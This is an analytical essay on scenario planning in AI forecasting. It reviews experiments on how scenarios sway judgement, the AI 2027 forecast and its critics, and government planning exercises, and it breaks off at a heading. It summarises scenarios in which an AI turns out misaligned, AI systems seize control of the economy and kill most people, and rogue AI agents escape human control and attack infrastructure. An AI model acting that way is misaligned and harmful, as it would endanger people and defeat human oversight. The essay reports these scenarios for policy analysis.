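Open-minded experts were especially at risk, although they were generally better forecasters, as the investing site CXO Advisory notes in a summary of Tetlock's book. Tetlock called them "foxes" and experts who explain everything with one big idea "hedgehogs". Collins reports in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that when events surprised them, foxes changed their estimates by about 59% of the amount that probability theory required, and hedgehogs by only 19%. Being willing to change one's mind is useful when the evidence is good, but it can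 also make a person easier to sway with a vivid story.

Suppose an official gives a 30% chance that AI progress will stall this decade, 50% that it will continue steadily and 20% that it will accelerate sharply. The official then reads a detailed story about each, finds all three more convincing than before, and raises the figures to 40%, 60% and 50%, which add up to 150%. Dividing each by 1.5 brings the total back to 100%, with 27%, 40% and 33%. But the estimate for a sharp acceleration has still risen from 20% to 33%, and there is no way to tell from the arithmetic whether the official learned something from the third story or merely found it better written.

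The inflated total is at least a sign that something has gone wrong. If the official had read only the third story and been asked only about that possibility, the increase from 20% to 50% would have looked like an ordinary change of mind.

### Experts with real decisions to make

Most of these experiments used students, and forecasting the murder rate in Chicago is unlike planning for an organisation. *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) found only three earlier experiments on whether scenario planning changes managers' judgement, all with students. Two were the experiments by Schoemaker and by Kuhn and Sniezek. In the third, from 2013, Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf found that using scenarios reduced framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same outcomes are described as gains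 instead of losses. Their participants also thought they had made better decisions, though people's opinions of their own decisions are weak evidence of quality.

Phadnis and colleagues studied experts advising American transport agencies on what to build over the next 30 years. They held three one-day workshops for invited shippers, carriers, officials and others. The experts first said whether the agency should make each investment and how sure they were. Each then spent the morning on one scenario, assigned at random within each type of organisation. In the afternoon, everyone heard about all the scenarios. The experts answered the same questions again after each session.

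Experts at a workshop for an ocean port changed 70% of their individual judgements after seeing scenarios. Some became surer and others less sure, so average confidence was almost the same at the end of the day (81.4%) as before they saw any scenarios (81.1%).

Judgements that changed after the morning session tended to move in line with the expert's assigned scenario. Among changed judgements about investments that were useful in that scenario, 63% had become more favourable, compared with 47% of all changed judgements. For investments that were wasteful in the scenario, 69% had become less favourable, compared with 53% overall. The experts were judging what the agency should do, and their randomly assigned scenarios gave them no evidence about which future was likely. An expert might reasonably have discovered a new use for a railway line while thinking about the scenario, but an expert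 assigned a different scenario would have discovered different uses. Advice from people who have studied only one scenario therefore depends partly on which one they were assigned.

Experts changed 37% of the judgements they had started out certain about, compared with 71% of all judgements. Scenarios may therefore have the least effect on the people whom planners most want to make reconsider, although some of the experts who were certain may have been right.

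The third workshop, at a federal agency, produced the best evidence that scenarios make experts more flexible. Twenty-seven experts chose among four investment strategies for each of 13 types of infrastructure. The least flexible strategy was to carry out specific projects, and the most flexible was to set money aside for that type of infrastructure and decide on projects later. The experts chose the least flexible strategy 65% of the time before considering several scenarios and 50% of the time afterward. They chose the second most flexible strategy more often, going from 12% to 23%, and the most flexible went from 7% to 11%.

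None of the workshops had a control group, because the agencies wanted every expert's advice. A day of discussing an uncertain future might have made people more cautious even without scenarios. The statistical test also treated the 351 answers as independent, although they came from only 27 people, so it overstates how certain the result is. Still, it is encouraging that people who heard about several futures moved towards plans they could change.

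### Whether organisations act on scenarios

Making managers more open-minded helps an organisation only if it then acts differently. *Scenario Planning as Organizational Intervention* (Balarezo and Nielsen, 2017) reviewed 137 articles and found little solid evidence that scenario planning improves thinking, learning or performance. The largest before-and-after survey of managers' thinking that it describes covered 129 people in ten firms. That survey found mild signs of change but had no control group. Another study found no change in participants' views. The review found only two studies of performance, and neither was convincing.

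Lisa Sedor found that financial analysts made more optimistic forecasts when managers who had reported disappointing results presented their plans for improvement as a scenario.

Many scenarios may be too conventional to broaden anyone's thinking. Balarezo and Nielsen cite a review of 13 scenario studies of Russia's future, which found that all of them described similar futures, usually a best case, a worst case and a continuation of current trends. In another review, only half of the 22 scenario studies included a sharp break with the past.

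At Shell, Wack was shocked that so few decision centres acted on the 1972 scenarios, and decided that his team had been wrong to aim for a good document. Managers make decisions using a mental picture of their business, so the scenarios had to change that picture. In 1973 the team gave different parts of the company different messages, telling exploration and production managers that they were about to lose most of their concessions, and refining and marketing managers that their industry was about to become a low-growth one.

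Wack considered the 1973 scenarios a success. He also wrote that the events of October convinced any remaining doubters, so it is hard to know how many managers the scenarios would have convinced without an oil embargo.

In 2005 a new director of NASA's Johnson Space Center, which runs American human spaceflight, asked for a 20-year strategy. A team from outside the leadership wrote three scenarios, including one in which the centre would bring together the work of NASA, private companies and other countries. Many leaders thought commercial human spaceflight was unrealistic. At a retreat in 2006 they rejected the scenarios and wrote their own, which kept the centre's traditional role. The centre later formed partnerships with industry and adopted some of the team's ideas. *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty* (Chermack, Crawford and colleagues,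 2026) takes the case as a sign that scenarios can influence an organisation even after its leaders reject them. That may be right, but a growing commercial space industry would have pushed the centre in the same direction anyway.

Chermack and colleagues also summarise research by Wade and others on the public reports of 24 large Australian companies in six sectors exposed to climate change. Many of the companies treated climate scenarios, which reporting rules now require, as a box-ticking exercise. Most gave few details of how they had built the scenarios or what they assumed, and only some described specific changes to their investments, business models or handling of risk. Wade's team also thought companies could choose scenarios that made them look good. Managers can use scenarios in ways that public reports don't mention, but companies have little reason to hide that they took a climate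 scenario seriously. A government that required AI companies to publish scenarios could expect similar reports unless it also asked what each company had changed as a result.

Chermack and colleagues nevertheless refer to scenario planning's "proven advantages". The team includes Schoemaker and Phadnis, whose own experiments support only the narrower claim that scenarios can widen people's ranges and make them somewhat more willing to choose flexible plans. In a 2013 survey cited in McKinsey's *Overcoming obstacles to effective scenario planning*, 40% of the users surveyed said the method had little effectiveness.

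### Opening minds by biasing estimates

If Schoemaker's explanation is right, scenarios open minds by biasing estimates, and whether a reader becomes more accurate depends on their starting estimate. Suppose the evidence supports a 5% chance that thieves will steal a leading AI model next year. A detailed story about a theft might move an official who had never considered it from 0.5% to 3%, which is closer to 5%. The same story might move a security researcher from 10% to 20%, making their estimate less accurate. The claim that scenarios open minds without biasing estimates is therefore probably false as a general rule, though the bias can help people who have barely considered a possibility.

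None of the experiments described here used AI scenarios, so applying their results to AI takes some inference. People who read an AI scenario online are in much the same position as Kuhn and Sniezek's participants, since someone else wrote the story and they may read only one. These readers are probably at more risk of false confidence than planners who write several scenarios of their own and argue about them.

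One easy precaution is to ask for numbers of people instead of percentages, which Tversky and Kahneman found reduced mistakes. When they asked students what percentage of men had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 *and* had had one, 65% of the students gave a higher figure for the combination than for heart attacks alone. When they asked how many men out of 100, only 25% did. A planner could similarly ask in how many of 100 possible futures a theft occurs, and in how many a theft occurs and leads to a war.

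Training may also help. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) report in *Developing expert political judgment* that less than an hour of training in avoiding biases improved Brier scores by 6–11% in forecasting tournaments sponsored by US intelligence agencies. One version of the training taught people to develop scenarios and, according to Collins in *Better forecasting*, to make sure the probabilities of all the options added up to 100%.

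Planners can also ask readers to estimate probabilities before they read the scenario and again afterwards. If the estimate for theft of a model jumps from 2% to 15%, planners should ask readers what they learned. A reader might answer that a company's staff can copy its model onto a portable drive, which others can check. A reader who only found the thief convincing should probably go back to 2%.

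## AI 2027, a scenario offered as a forecast

*AI 2027* is hard to classify as either a scenario or a forecast. Published in April 2025, it tells the story, a few months at a time, of an AI company that automates its own research and then struggles to control the result. But Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) gave their goal as "predictive accuracy" and included many dates and figures so that people could check the story later. Shell's planners, by contrast, had wanted their scenarios to be plausible above all.

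In the story, a fictional American company called OpenBrain automates coding in early 2027. China steals its best model, which intensifies the race between the two countries. Later that year, OpenBrain's staff find signs that their AI is misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its developers did not intend, and a committee of officials and executives votes on whether to slow down. The story then splits into two endings. In the "race" ending, the company carries on and has superintelligence by December 2027. AI systems gradually take control of the economy, then kill almost everyone in 2030. In the "slowdown" ending, the company takes a few months to switch to safer methods, which work.

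### How the authors wrote it

Eli Lifland wrote a first draft of AI 2027 in early 2024 with some help from Daniel Kokotajlo, and Thomas Larsen joined them around the middle of the year. Romeo Dean forecast computing power and security, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it more engaging. The team wrote the scenario one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025, until they reached an ending. They then scrapped that version and repeated the process. They drew on extrapolated trends, about 25 tabletop war games and comments from more than 100 people.

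The forecasts and the story influenced each other unevenly, Lifland explained in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an episode of the AI safety research podcast AXRP. The team forecast computing power early and used the figures directly in the story. For the AI's goals, they listed several hypotheses and used the one they considered most likely, although Lifland recalls giving it a probability of only about 10% or 20%. The detailed forecasts of timelines and takeoff came late. By then, moving the story to 2028 or halving the speed of takeoff would have required a lot of rewriting, so the team changed little.

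The date in the title was therefore close to Kokotajlo's median when the writing began, but his median had moved later by the time the story came out. A forecaster can quickly change an estimate from 2027 to 2028, but changing the date in a long scenario means revising every later event that depends on it. This is a practical reason to doubt that such a scenario will match its writers' best forecast on the day it appears.

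The authors thought the race ending more likely. They wrote the other partly because a single ending might have made them look too confident, and partly to find out what success would require. For a while they tried to write an ending in which humanity survives even though a two- or three-month delay is too short to solve alignment, but they could not find geopolitical assumptions that seemed realistic to them. That failure may be one of the project's more useful results, and it came from trying to write a coherent story rather than estimating a probability.

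### The most likely year and the median

In November 2025 the authors added a note to the website "to prevent misunderstandings", explaining that they did not know exactly when AGI would be built. At publication, they had considered 2027 the most likely year, though their median estimates were somewhat later.

The most likely year is the mode of a distribution. The median is the date by which the event has a 50% chance of having happened. The two differ for AI timelines because AGI could take decades longer than expected but can't arrive in the past. An invented forecast made in April 2025 shows the effect:

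| Year AGI arrives | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2025–26 | 8% | 8% |
| 2027 | 18% | 26% |
| 2028 | 15% | 41% |
| 2029 | 12% | 53% |
| 2030 | 9% | 62% |
| 2031–35 (5% a year) | 25% | 87% |
| Later or never | 13% | 100% |

The mode is 2027 and the median is 2029. This forecaster can truthfully call 2027 the most likely year while giving a 74% chance that AGI arrives later or never. Suppose disappointing news leads the forecaster to move three percentage points from each of 2027, 2028 and 2029 to the last row. The median moves to 2030, but 2027 is still the most likely year. Kokotajlo's forecast changed in a similar way. His median for AGI went from 2028 at publication to 2030 in early 2026, while his most likely year moved much less, to around 2028 or 2029.

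A scenario has to be set in some year, and the most likely year is a defensible choice. But the authors' medians implied that events would probably unfold more slowly than in AI 2027, and few readers will infer that from its title. Lifland told AXRP that people focused on the date more than the team had expected.

### "What 2026 looks like"

AI 2027 cites an earlier forecast by Kokotajlo to support its method. In August 2021, more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT, he published a year-by-year story called "What 2026 looks like". He predicted chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps, and improving answers by using more computing power on each one. He also predicted sweeping export controls on AI chips and training runs that cost $100 million.

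In *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Alexander lists some of Kokotajlo's forecasting errors. Kokotajlo expected the United States to restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024 and AI to beat people at the strategy game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened sooner, in late 2022. He also predicted a rise in AI-generated propaganda that did not materialise.

This record is impressive, but it is only one essay, and people reread it because its predictions had held up. Others presumably made predictions in 2021 that everyone has forgotten. The essay also stopped at 2026, before any intelligence explosion. Its record is good evidence that Kokotajlo understood where language models were heading, but much weaker evidence that he can predict a takeoff or how governments would respond to one.

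### Grading the predictions

In February 2026 the authors graded their predictions for 2025. They mainly asked how fast each quantity had moved compared with the story. Roughly speaking, if the story has a figure rising from 10 to 20 over a year and it actually reaches 16, the pace is 60%. The overall pace was about 65%, according to AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), and most of the predictions without numbers were on schedule. The individual results varied a good deal:

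| Measure | In *AI 2027* | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue in 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's lead over its US rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

Respondents to a separate survey of forecasters were also too optimistic about the coding test, predicting a score of 88% by the end of 2025 when the actual score was 81%. They expected only about half the combined revenue that the AI companies achieved, whereas *AI 2027* only slightly underestimated the leading company's revenue.

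Some grades depend on which version of the prediction is used. The length of coding tasks that AI could complete 80% of the time grew almost exactly as fast as in a typical run of the authors' timeline model that reached superhuman coding in March 2027. But it grew only 66% as fast as the line on a graph that the authors had shared, which contained an error.

The score for how much AI speeds up research was especially low, at 17%. In a discussion at Second Thoughts, one of the authors said this was mostly because they had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping at the start. To use invented figures, if the scenario has the speed-up rising from 1.2 to 1.5 in a year, and the authors later decide that it rose from 1.05 to 1.25, the actual increase was 0.2, or two thirds of the predicted 0.3. Measured from the original starting point of 1.2, however, the increase was only 0.05, or 17%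 of the prediction.

The AI 2027 team used these grades to revise its forecasts. At 65% of the scenario's pace, the 21 months from April 2025 to the start of 2027 become about 32, and the takeoff, which the scenario places within 2027, runs from late 2027 to mid-2029. The team also expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly, which moved the takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

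In August, Lifland and colleagues graded the story again and put the pace at 70–90%. The two figures are not directly comparable because they had dropped some older predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, on which the story had done badly. They considered the early 2026 part, "Coding Automation", very accurate. They judged the next part, "China Wakes Up", less accurate because they saw no sign that the Chinese government had consolidated the country's AI projects. Their largest numerical error concerned public attention to AI. The survey they had chosen to measure it showed no increase, though they thought AI had plainly become more prominent.

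Outsiders have also checked parts of the scenario. *AI 2027* predicted that AI agents would score about 65% on a test of computer use in August 2025. *Checking in on AI-2027* found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 62% in late September, though on a revised version of the test, and called the prediction remarkably accurate. The independent *AI 2027 Tracker* has a page for each prediction, listing the evidence for and against it and what would change its status. Naam is much less favourable, arguing that between June and October 2026 the length of real tasks OpenAI's models could handle inside the company grew far more slowly than *AI 2027* had predicted.

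A single figure for pace makes sense only if the world is following roughly the scenario's path at a different speed. The authors tell forecasters to check first whether events are "veering off in a different direction entirely", but they judge for themselves whether this has happened. In August 2026 the leading American companies were closer together than in the scenario, and China had not reacted as predicted. For a diplomat, these differences could matter more than whether progress on benchmarks is at 70% or 90% of the expected pace.

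### How the authors' forecasts moved

The authors' medians moved later during 2025 and then earlier again during 2026. The milestones differ from one date to the next, so only some of the entries can be compared directly:

| Date | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI in 2028 | Superhuman coder in 2030 |
| Early 2026 | Automated Coder in late 2029, AGI in 2030 | Automated Coder in 2032, AGI in 2035 |
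| April 2026 | Automated Coder in mid-2028 | Automated Coder earlier by a similar amount |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher in 2027 | Superhuman AI researcher in 2027 |

The group moved to later dates with its December 2025 model, which put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the old model had, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then reversed part of the change. The forecasting company FutureSearch, whose forecasters had made longer estimates using *AI 2027*'s timeline model, said that the *AI 2027* team moved towards those estimates in 2025 and "snapped back" early the next year. FutureSearch's staff had at first found the scenario far-fetched, but a year later they thought many of its specific predictions were "scarily close" to reality.

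When the medians moved later, some people took it as a retraction. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that AGI was not coming during Donald Trump's second term "and never was". That went too far, because the forecasters still thought 2027 quite possible. Kokotajlo still gave about a 20% chance of AGI by the end of that year.

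After METR's November report on Anthropic, Lifland moved his median forecast for a superhuman AI researcher from about 2030 to 2027. According to *Quickly, There's No Time*, he and Kokotajlo calculated that, if METR was right, AI was speeding up research as much as it does five months later in the scenario. Kokotajlo wrote that the intelligence explosion would apparently happen "in 2027 after all".

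Only three months earlier, the authors had judged that events were moving more slowly than the scenario. Both judgements could be right, because the August grade averaged several measures, including revenue and public attention, while the November figure concerned AI's effect on research inside one company and may not apply to others. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that OpenAI published richer data that month and, on a measure similar to METR's, found only a small increase in its own rate of progress.

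Forecasters should change their minds when the evidence surprises them, but medians that move by two or three years within a few months are an unreliable basis for any plan that depends on getting the year right.

### What was wrong with the timeline model

In June 2025 a physicist who blogs as titotal published a long criticism of the model behind the story's dates. One of the main targets was a version in which each doubling in the length of tasks AI can complete takes 10% less time than the one before. Infinitely many doublings would then take only ten times as long as the first. If the first takes five months, under this version AI will be able to do tasks of any length within 50 months, however little it can do today.

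Suppose that a superhuman coder needs to complete tasks that take a person a month, or about 167 working hours. These are the waits if the first doubling takes five months:

| Tasks AI can do at the start | Each doubling 10% shorter | Every doubling five months |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 31 months | 47 months |
| 1 second | 43 months | 96 months |

If each doubling in capability takes less time than the last, starting with AI 900 times less capable delays the forecast date by only a year. The shape of the curve largely determines the date, and titotal argued that AI 2027 had little evidence for that shape.

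Lifland agreed with some of titotal's technical points, and the team changed the model. Another critic, Peter Johnson, had already found problems with it. titotal also objected to presenting rough models as serious research that people might base life decisions on. Lifland thought this objection was too dismissive of the whole exercise.

The authors can reply that they built the model late and used it mainly to explain their reasoning, so it hardly affected the story. That is fair, but it means the story's date rested mostly on Kokotajlo's judgement. In early 2024 he thought AI was already very good at most things other than long tasks with many steps, and that companies mainly had to train it to do those. He may turn out to be right, but titotal's criticism of the model will still be correct even if a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027.

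### Whether plausible steps make an implausible whole

Marcus accepted that the story was conceivable, but called it "a work of fiction" and thought the future was vastly more likely to go some other way. Taken literally, this is true, and the authors agree that they depict only one of many possible futures. But it is true of any detailed scenario, including one in which AI progress stalls, so it isn't an objection to *AI 2027* in particular.

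It is fairer to ask whether the claims the authors meant seriously are likely to be true together. Lifland says they tried to describe what they thought most likely on the big questions, such as timing, misalignment and government involvement, and filled in details they knew were improbable. Even the deaths of almost everyone in 2030 are partly such a detail, since Lifland puts the chance that a misaligned AI in control would kill all humans at under 50%. The story presents both kinds of event in much the same way, so readers can't easily tell which ones its authors firmly expect and which they more or less made up.

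Choosing the most likely event at every step also leaves out too many surprises. Lifland gives the example of an extraordinary event that has a 3% chance of happening each month. A writer who always chooses the more likely outcome will never include it, yet it has a 63% chance of happening at least once in the 33 months from April 2025 to the end of 2027 (1 − 0.97³³). If many such events are possible, the most likely exact sequence is strangely uneventful. AI 2027 tries to allow for this, and Lifland thinks it should probably have included more surprises, though critics would then have had more improbable details to attack.

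"Predictive accuracy" is therefore an ambiguous goal for a story. It could mean describing the most likely sequence of events or one with a typical number of surprises, and these can be very different.

AI 2027's best defence of its detail is that it makes disagreement specific. A reader who finds the ending absurd can find the first event they don't believe and say why. One reader might doubt that China could steal the model, while another might doubt that AI research could speed up so much without far more computing power. AI 2027 also offered thousands of dollars in prizes for the best alternative scenarios.

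This has worked to some extent. FutureSearch's forecasters, for instance, attributed their later dates to research bottlenecks, AI companies' commercial incentives and government intervention, all of which people can look for as events unfold. But Lifland was disappointed by how few good alternatives people wrote. Some critics may also find every event believable and still think that the story omits dozens of others that could have changed its course, which is hard to show by going through it line by line.

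### When a forecast changes what it predicts

A published account of the future can change events, an effect often called reflexivity. Moore's law is a mostly harmless example. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who then ran research at the chipmaker Fairchild Semiconductor, predicted that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling every year for a decade. In 1975 he changed the interval to two years. Chipmakers came to treat the prediction as a schedule. From the 1990s the industry published roadmaps for suppliers, listing what each new generation of chips would require, and companies invested to keep up because they expected their rivals to do the same. The prediction held for decades partly because people worked to make it true, and few objected because almost everyone wanted better chips.

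*AI 2027* was also meant to influence people, but most of the future it describes is one that Lifland and his co-authors want to avoid. Lifland told AXRP that a scenario feels more pressing and real to readers than an abstract argument does. Given the experiments on scenarios and judgement, he is probably right, but the same effect can make readers overestimate how likely the story is.

A government official who reads *AI 2027* might respond by slowing AI development, which would make the scenario less accurate, while an investor might put more money into AI and make it more accurate. Marcus worried about the second effect and compared the scenario to marketing for companies like OpenAI and Anthropic, since it suggests that AGI is imminent. He also thought it had shaped American policy, noting that Vice President JD Vance had mentioned it and that many of its points resembled Washington's.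 The resemblance is weak evidence of influence. Before *AI 2027* appeared, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years, so officials and investors could have picked up the idea from them.

Reflexivity also makes the forecasts harder to score. If the story frightened governments into a pause in early 2027, superhuman AI would fail to arrive on time, and the authors would presumably be delighted. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues announced that from then on they would forecast what happens if AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Until then they had not been clear about this. Their supplementary materials implied that the forecasts allowed for slowdowns such as government intervention, but some of the authors had in fact been assuming that there would be none. (Their next scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, describes what they want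 to happen, and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) calls it "a wish list".)

Under the new condition, a government pause would not count against the forecast, but smaller delays are harder to classify. A company might postpone a training run because it fears regulation, because its safety team objects or because it cannot get enough chips. Unless the authors decide in advance which of these delays count as deliberate, they could attribute almost any missed date to caution.

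## How takeoff and capability scenarios are used in AI planning

*AI 2027* was an attempt to predict what would happen. People who write AI scenarios for governments mostly have other aims. Some want officials to consider a wider range of futures. Others put officials in an imaginary crisis and ask what they would do, or test a proposal by describing a world that adopts it. Scenarios meant to widen the range of futures can leave out most of the detail that a test of a proposal depends on.

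### Widening the range

In 2023, the UK Government Office for Science wrote five scenarios for 2030. They differ in how capable and safe AI is, who owns it, how widely people use it and how well countries cooperate. In "AI Disappoints", progress falls short of expectations. In "Advanced AI on a Knife Edge", one system has become so general that nobody can test it for every use. The office gave no probabilities for the scenarios, and none is built around AI rapidly improving itself.

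The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, published a simpler set of scenarios in 2026, in which AI progress to 2030 stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. If it accelerates, AI matches or exceeds people at most or all cognitive tasks. The OECD treated all four scenarios as plausible.

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) cut its grid of 512 combinations to five scenarios. CFG's *The future of AI* presents them using only two variables: whether progress is gradual or is fast because AI automates research, and whether one dominant developer or several competitors control the leading systems. CFG says that it has not defined these variables precisely and that each scenario's position on them is approximate. Each scenario has two endings, which can differ greatly. In the "Plateau" scenario, the leading company bets on one last enormous training run. In one ending, the run disappoints,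 investors pull out, and cheap, modest AI spreads widely. In the other, the run succeeds, and four months later a rival releases a comparable model with open weights. A research collective then breaks the model's safeguards, and ransomware attacks overwhelm retailers, logistics networks and local governments.

The Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, gives the most space to superintelligence. In March 2025 it held a one-day workshop in Ottawa with the Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's cabinet. About 30 security officials, AI researchers and people from industry took part. *AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, describes five possible trajectories for AI capability, from a stall to exponential growth, and combines them with how well people can control AI and how many developers are at the frontier. Participants discussed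 five of the resulting scenarios for 2030. In three of them, superintelligence already exists, as several controllable systems, a single controllable system, or at least one system that nobody can control.

| Scenarios | What varies | Likelihoods | Rapid takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government Office for Science | Capability, safety, ownership, use, international relations | None | No |
| OECD | Pace of progress | None, but all considered plausible | Human-level AI by 2030 in the fastest |
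| CFG | Pace of progress, concentration of control | No numbers | Yes, in one of five |
| CIGI | Capability, controllability, number of developers | No numbers, but a stall is called unlikely | Superintelligence by 2030 in three of five |

Even CIGI's wide range of scenarios does not include a world in which AI stays at about human level for several years, because the second scenario stops short of AGI and the third starts with superintelligence. A government that expects a slow takeoff would need to write that scenario itself. In the stall scenario, AI gets no more capable but also becomes easier to control, so officials cannot use it to learn what happens if AI stalls and stays unreliable.

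Combining variables can also mislead readers about causes. *A 2032 Takeoff Story* has two branches. In one, the United States wins the race but eventually loses control of its AI, and in the other, China wins and keeps control. The outcomes differ because the branches have different takeoff speeds, but the author had to add a disclaimer that they did not reflect a belief that China is better at preventing an AI takeover.

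Sets of scenarios also go out of date quickly. In CFG's Plateau scenario, published in 2025, models still make mistakes in basic reasoning in 2026, and progress levels off by the end of that year. Models have since solved famous open problems in mathematics. AI could still reach a plateau, but anyone who uses the scenario now should have the plateau start later and at a much higher level of capability.

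The factors that vary across a set of scenarios should depend on who will use it. Dynan and Elmendorf (2026) studied how AI could affect US federal debt, so their scenarios combine faster productivity growth, greater inequality, job losses and a larger share of income for owners of capital. They have little reason to distinguish a scenario with one leading AI company from a scenario with five unless the difference affects tax revenue.

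Authors who set out to widen the range of scenarios often end up arguing for a particular conclusion or policy. CFG chose not to assign probabilities to its scenarios, yet one of its main conclusions is that "non-disruptive AI scenarios are unlikely". It reasonably bases this on what existing AI can do, but readers could easily mistake it for a result of the scenario exercise. Cass-Beggs and da Mota recommend that nobody develop AGI or superintelligence until a legitimate process finds the risk tolerable. They are more careful to say why the matter is urgent, citing the current rate of progress, investment in AI and the stated views of scientists.

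Anthropic's *2028 AI leadership* describes two possible states of the competition between the United States and China in 2028. In one, democracies have a commanding lead, which Anthropic considers achievable if policymakers tighten controls now on the computing power available to Chinese laboratories. The scenarios mainly illustrate what Anthropic expects to happen if policymakers take its advice. An official using them for planning would also want a scenario in which the United States tightens the controls and China catches up anyway.

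### Rehearsing a decision

RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises ask people to advise the US president on an AI crisis. Each exercise takes two hours and has 10 to 16 players. In the usual version, they play the members of the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that handles such crises, and a facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. An expert briefs them on events 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world otherwise much like today's, and they discuss what to recommend. The situation then develops, usually for the worse, and they discuss it again.

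In *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) think the US government is more likely to react to one AGI crisis after another than to rely mainly on policy made in advance. They therefore think it should work out beforehand what it would want to know and be able to do in a crisis.

Rich Girven of RAND counted 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year, and RAND now puts the total in the hundreds. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three similar exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members.

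Two Moonshots, which RAND ran six times, is the scenario that bears most directly on takeoff. Players first learn from US intelligence that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company says it has crossed a threshold that amounts to AGI and asks the government for direct support.

All the players heard the same 12-month figure but disagreed about how long the government had to act. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) found in *Infinite Potential* that their answers depended on what they meant by AGI. Those who thought the first country to reach it would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, so fast that the government would have to bypass its usual procedures. Players also disagreed about which danger was worse. Those more worried about falling behind China wanted to speed up American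 AI or hold back China's, while those more worried about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead in return for an understanding with Beijing.

The importance of a lead in AGI depends on how AGI is defined. Suppose China reaches AGI six months before the United States. If AGI means software that can do most office work, China gets six months of cheaper office work, and the United States can probably catch up. But the United States might never catch up if AGI means a system that can quickly make itself superintelligent. Two advisers who use these different definitions would be giving a president very different warnings, even if both said "AGI in 12 months."

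However, the exercise does not show how much of the disagreement the definitions caused. A player who already favoured confronting China may have chosen a definition that justified it. RAND could test this by randomly assigning half the groups one written definition and half the other, much as Phadnis and colleagues randomly assigned scenarios to transport experts.

In another scenario, Robot Insurgency, players learn of a huge cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure that has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knows who is responsible until a week later in the story, when investigators attribute it to AI agents that have escaped human control and are spreading around the world. Fifty people played the four runs in 2025. Seventeen were current or former US government officials, seven of them senior, and the other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. Only one run was played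 entirely by officials.

The players' advice depended on whom they blamed. If China had launched the attack, they considered it an act of war, and some responses involved moving first in the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's immediate help to lock down networks. The United States could not easily do both. Players thought some measures were worth taking whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised and strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure. They also asked for capabilities the government would need to build beforehand, including ways to trace AI agents to their origin and to shut down particular kinds of robot without shutting down every robot.

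These requests are probably the most useful product of the exercises. Planners can learn from them what a group of informed people would want in a crisis but not have. The exercises are much weaker evidence about which response would work, because RAND writes the second turn in advance. A group gets the same news a week later whether it cooperated with China or threatened it in the first turn.

### Testing a proposal by writing out its world

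In 1972, Shell's planners worked out what would have to happen for their managers' expectations to come true, and found that it would take three miracles. The AI Futures Project recommends a similar test for policy proposals, which it calls scenario scrutiny. The proposal's author writes a plausible story in which people adopt the proposal and it makes the world better. If the author can't write one, the proposal probably has a serious flaw.

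AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* uses scenarios to test several policy proposals. Some people propose retraining workers in response to expected job losses, as governments have done before. But if AI can do all knowledge work, whoever writes the scenario has to specify which jobs the retrained workers move into and how long AI takes to learn those too. Others want the United States to "beat China" to AGI. That scenario has to continue past the victory, when China is perhaps a year behind, and include what the United States does with that year. Proposals for international agreements often assume that countries will keep their promises even when it is in their interest to cheat, so *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* suggests asking at each step whether everyone has already done whatever serves them best.

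Writing a story towards a desired ending is close to testing a scenario for coherence, except that the writer has to justify every step towards that ending. The best evidence that this helps comes from the AI Futures Project, which tried it on its own proposal. The team wanted the United States and China to agree to a pause before either had AI that could code better than any human. They then noticed that neither country could check whether the other was complying, since much of the technology for this did not exist. They went back and added a crash programme to develop it, and gave that programme a higher priority in their actual policy advice.

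The choice of scenario can decide the result, though. The authors consider how a law making AI companies liable for harm would work in their earlier scenario, AI 2027. In that scenario, OpenBrain has an AI that speeds up its research 50-fold and may be misaligned, and a Chinese rival is two months behind. Liability makes little difference because the company is choosing between losing the race and risking a catastrophe after which nobody may be left to sue. The same law might work well in a world where the main danger is criminals misusing AI. The authors acknowledge this and suggest that anyone with a modest proposal look for a scenario in which it matters, then ask how likely that scenario is and how much they had to contrive events to reach it.

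They also accept that passing the test is not enough. They compare the test to requiring a blueprint from a construction firm, which helps rule out bad bids but doesn't oblige anyone to hire the firm. They warn that writing a detailed story can make its writers too confident in it, and the experiments on scenarios and judgement give good reason to expect this.

### Plan A

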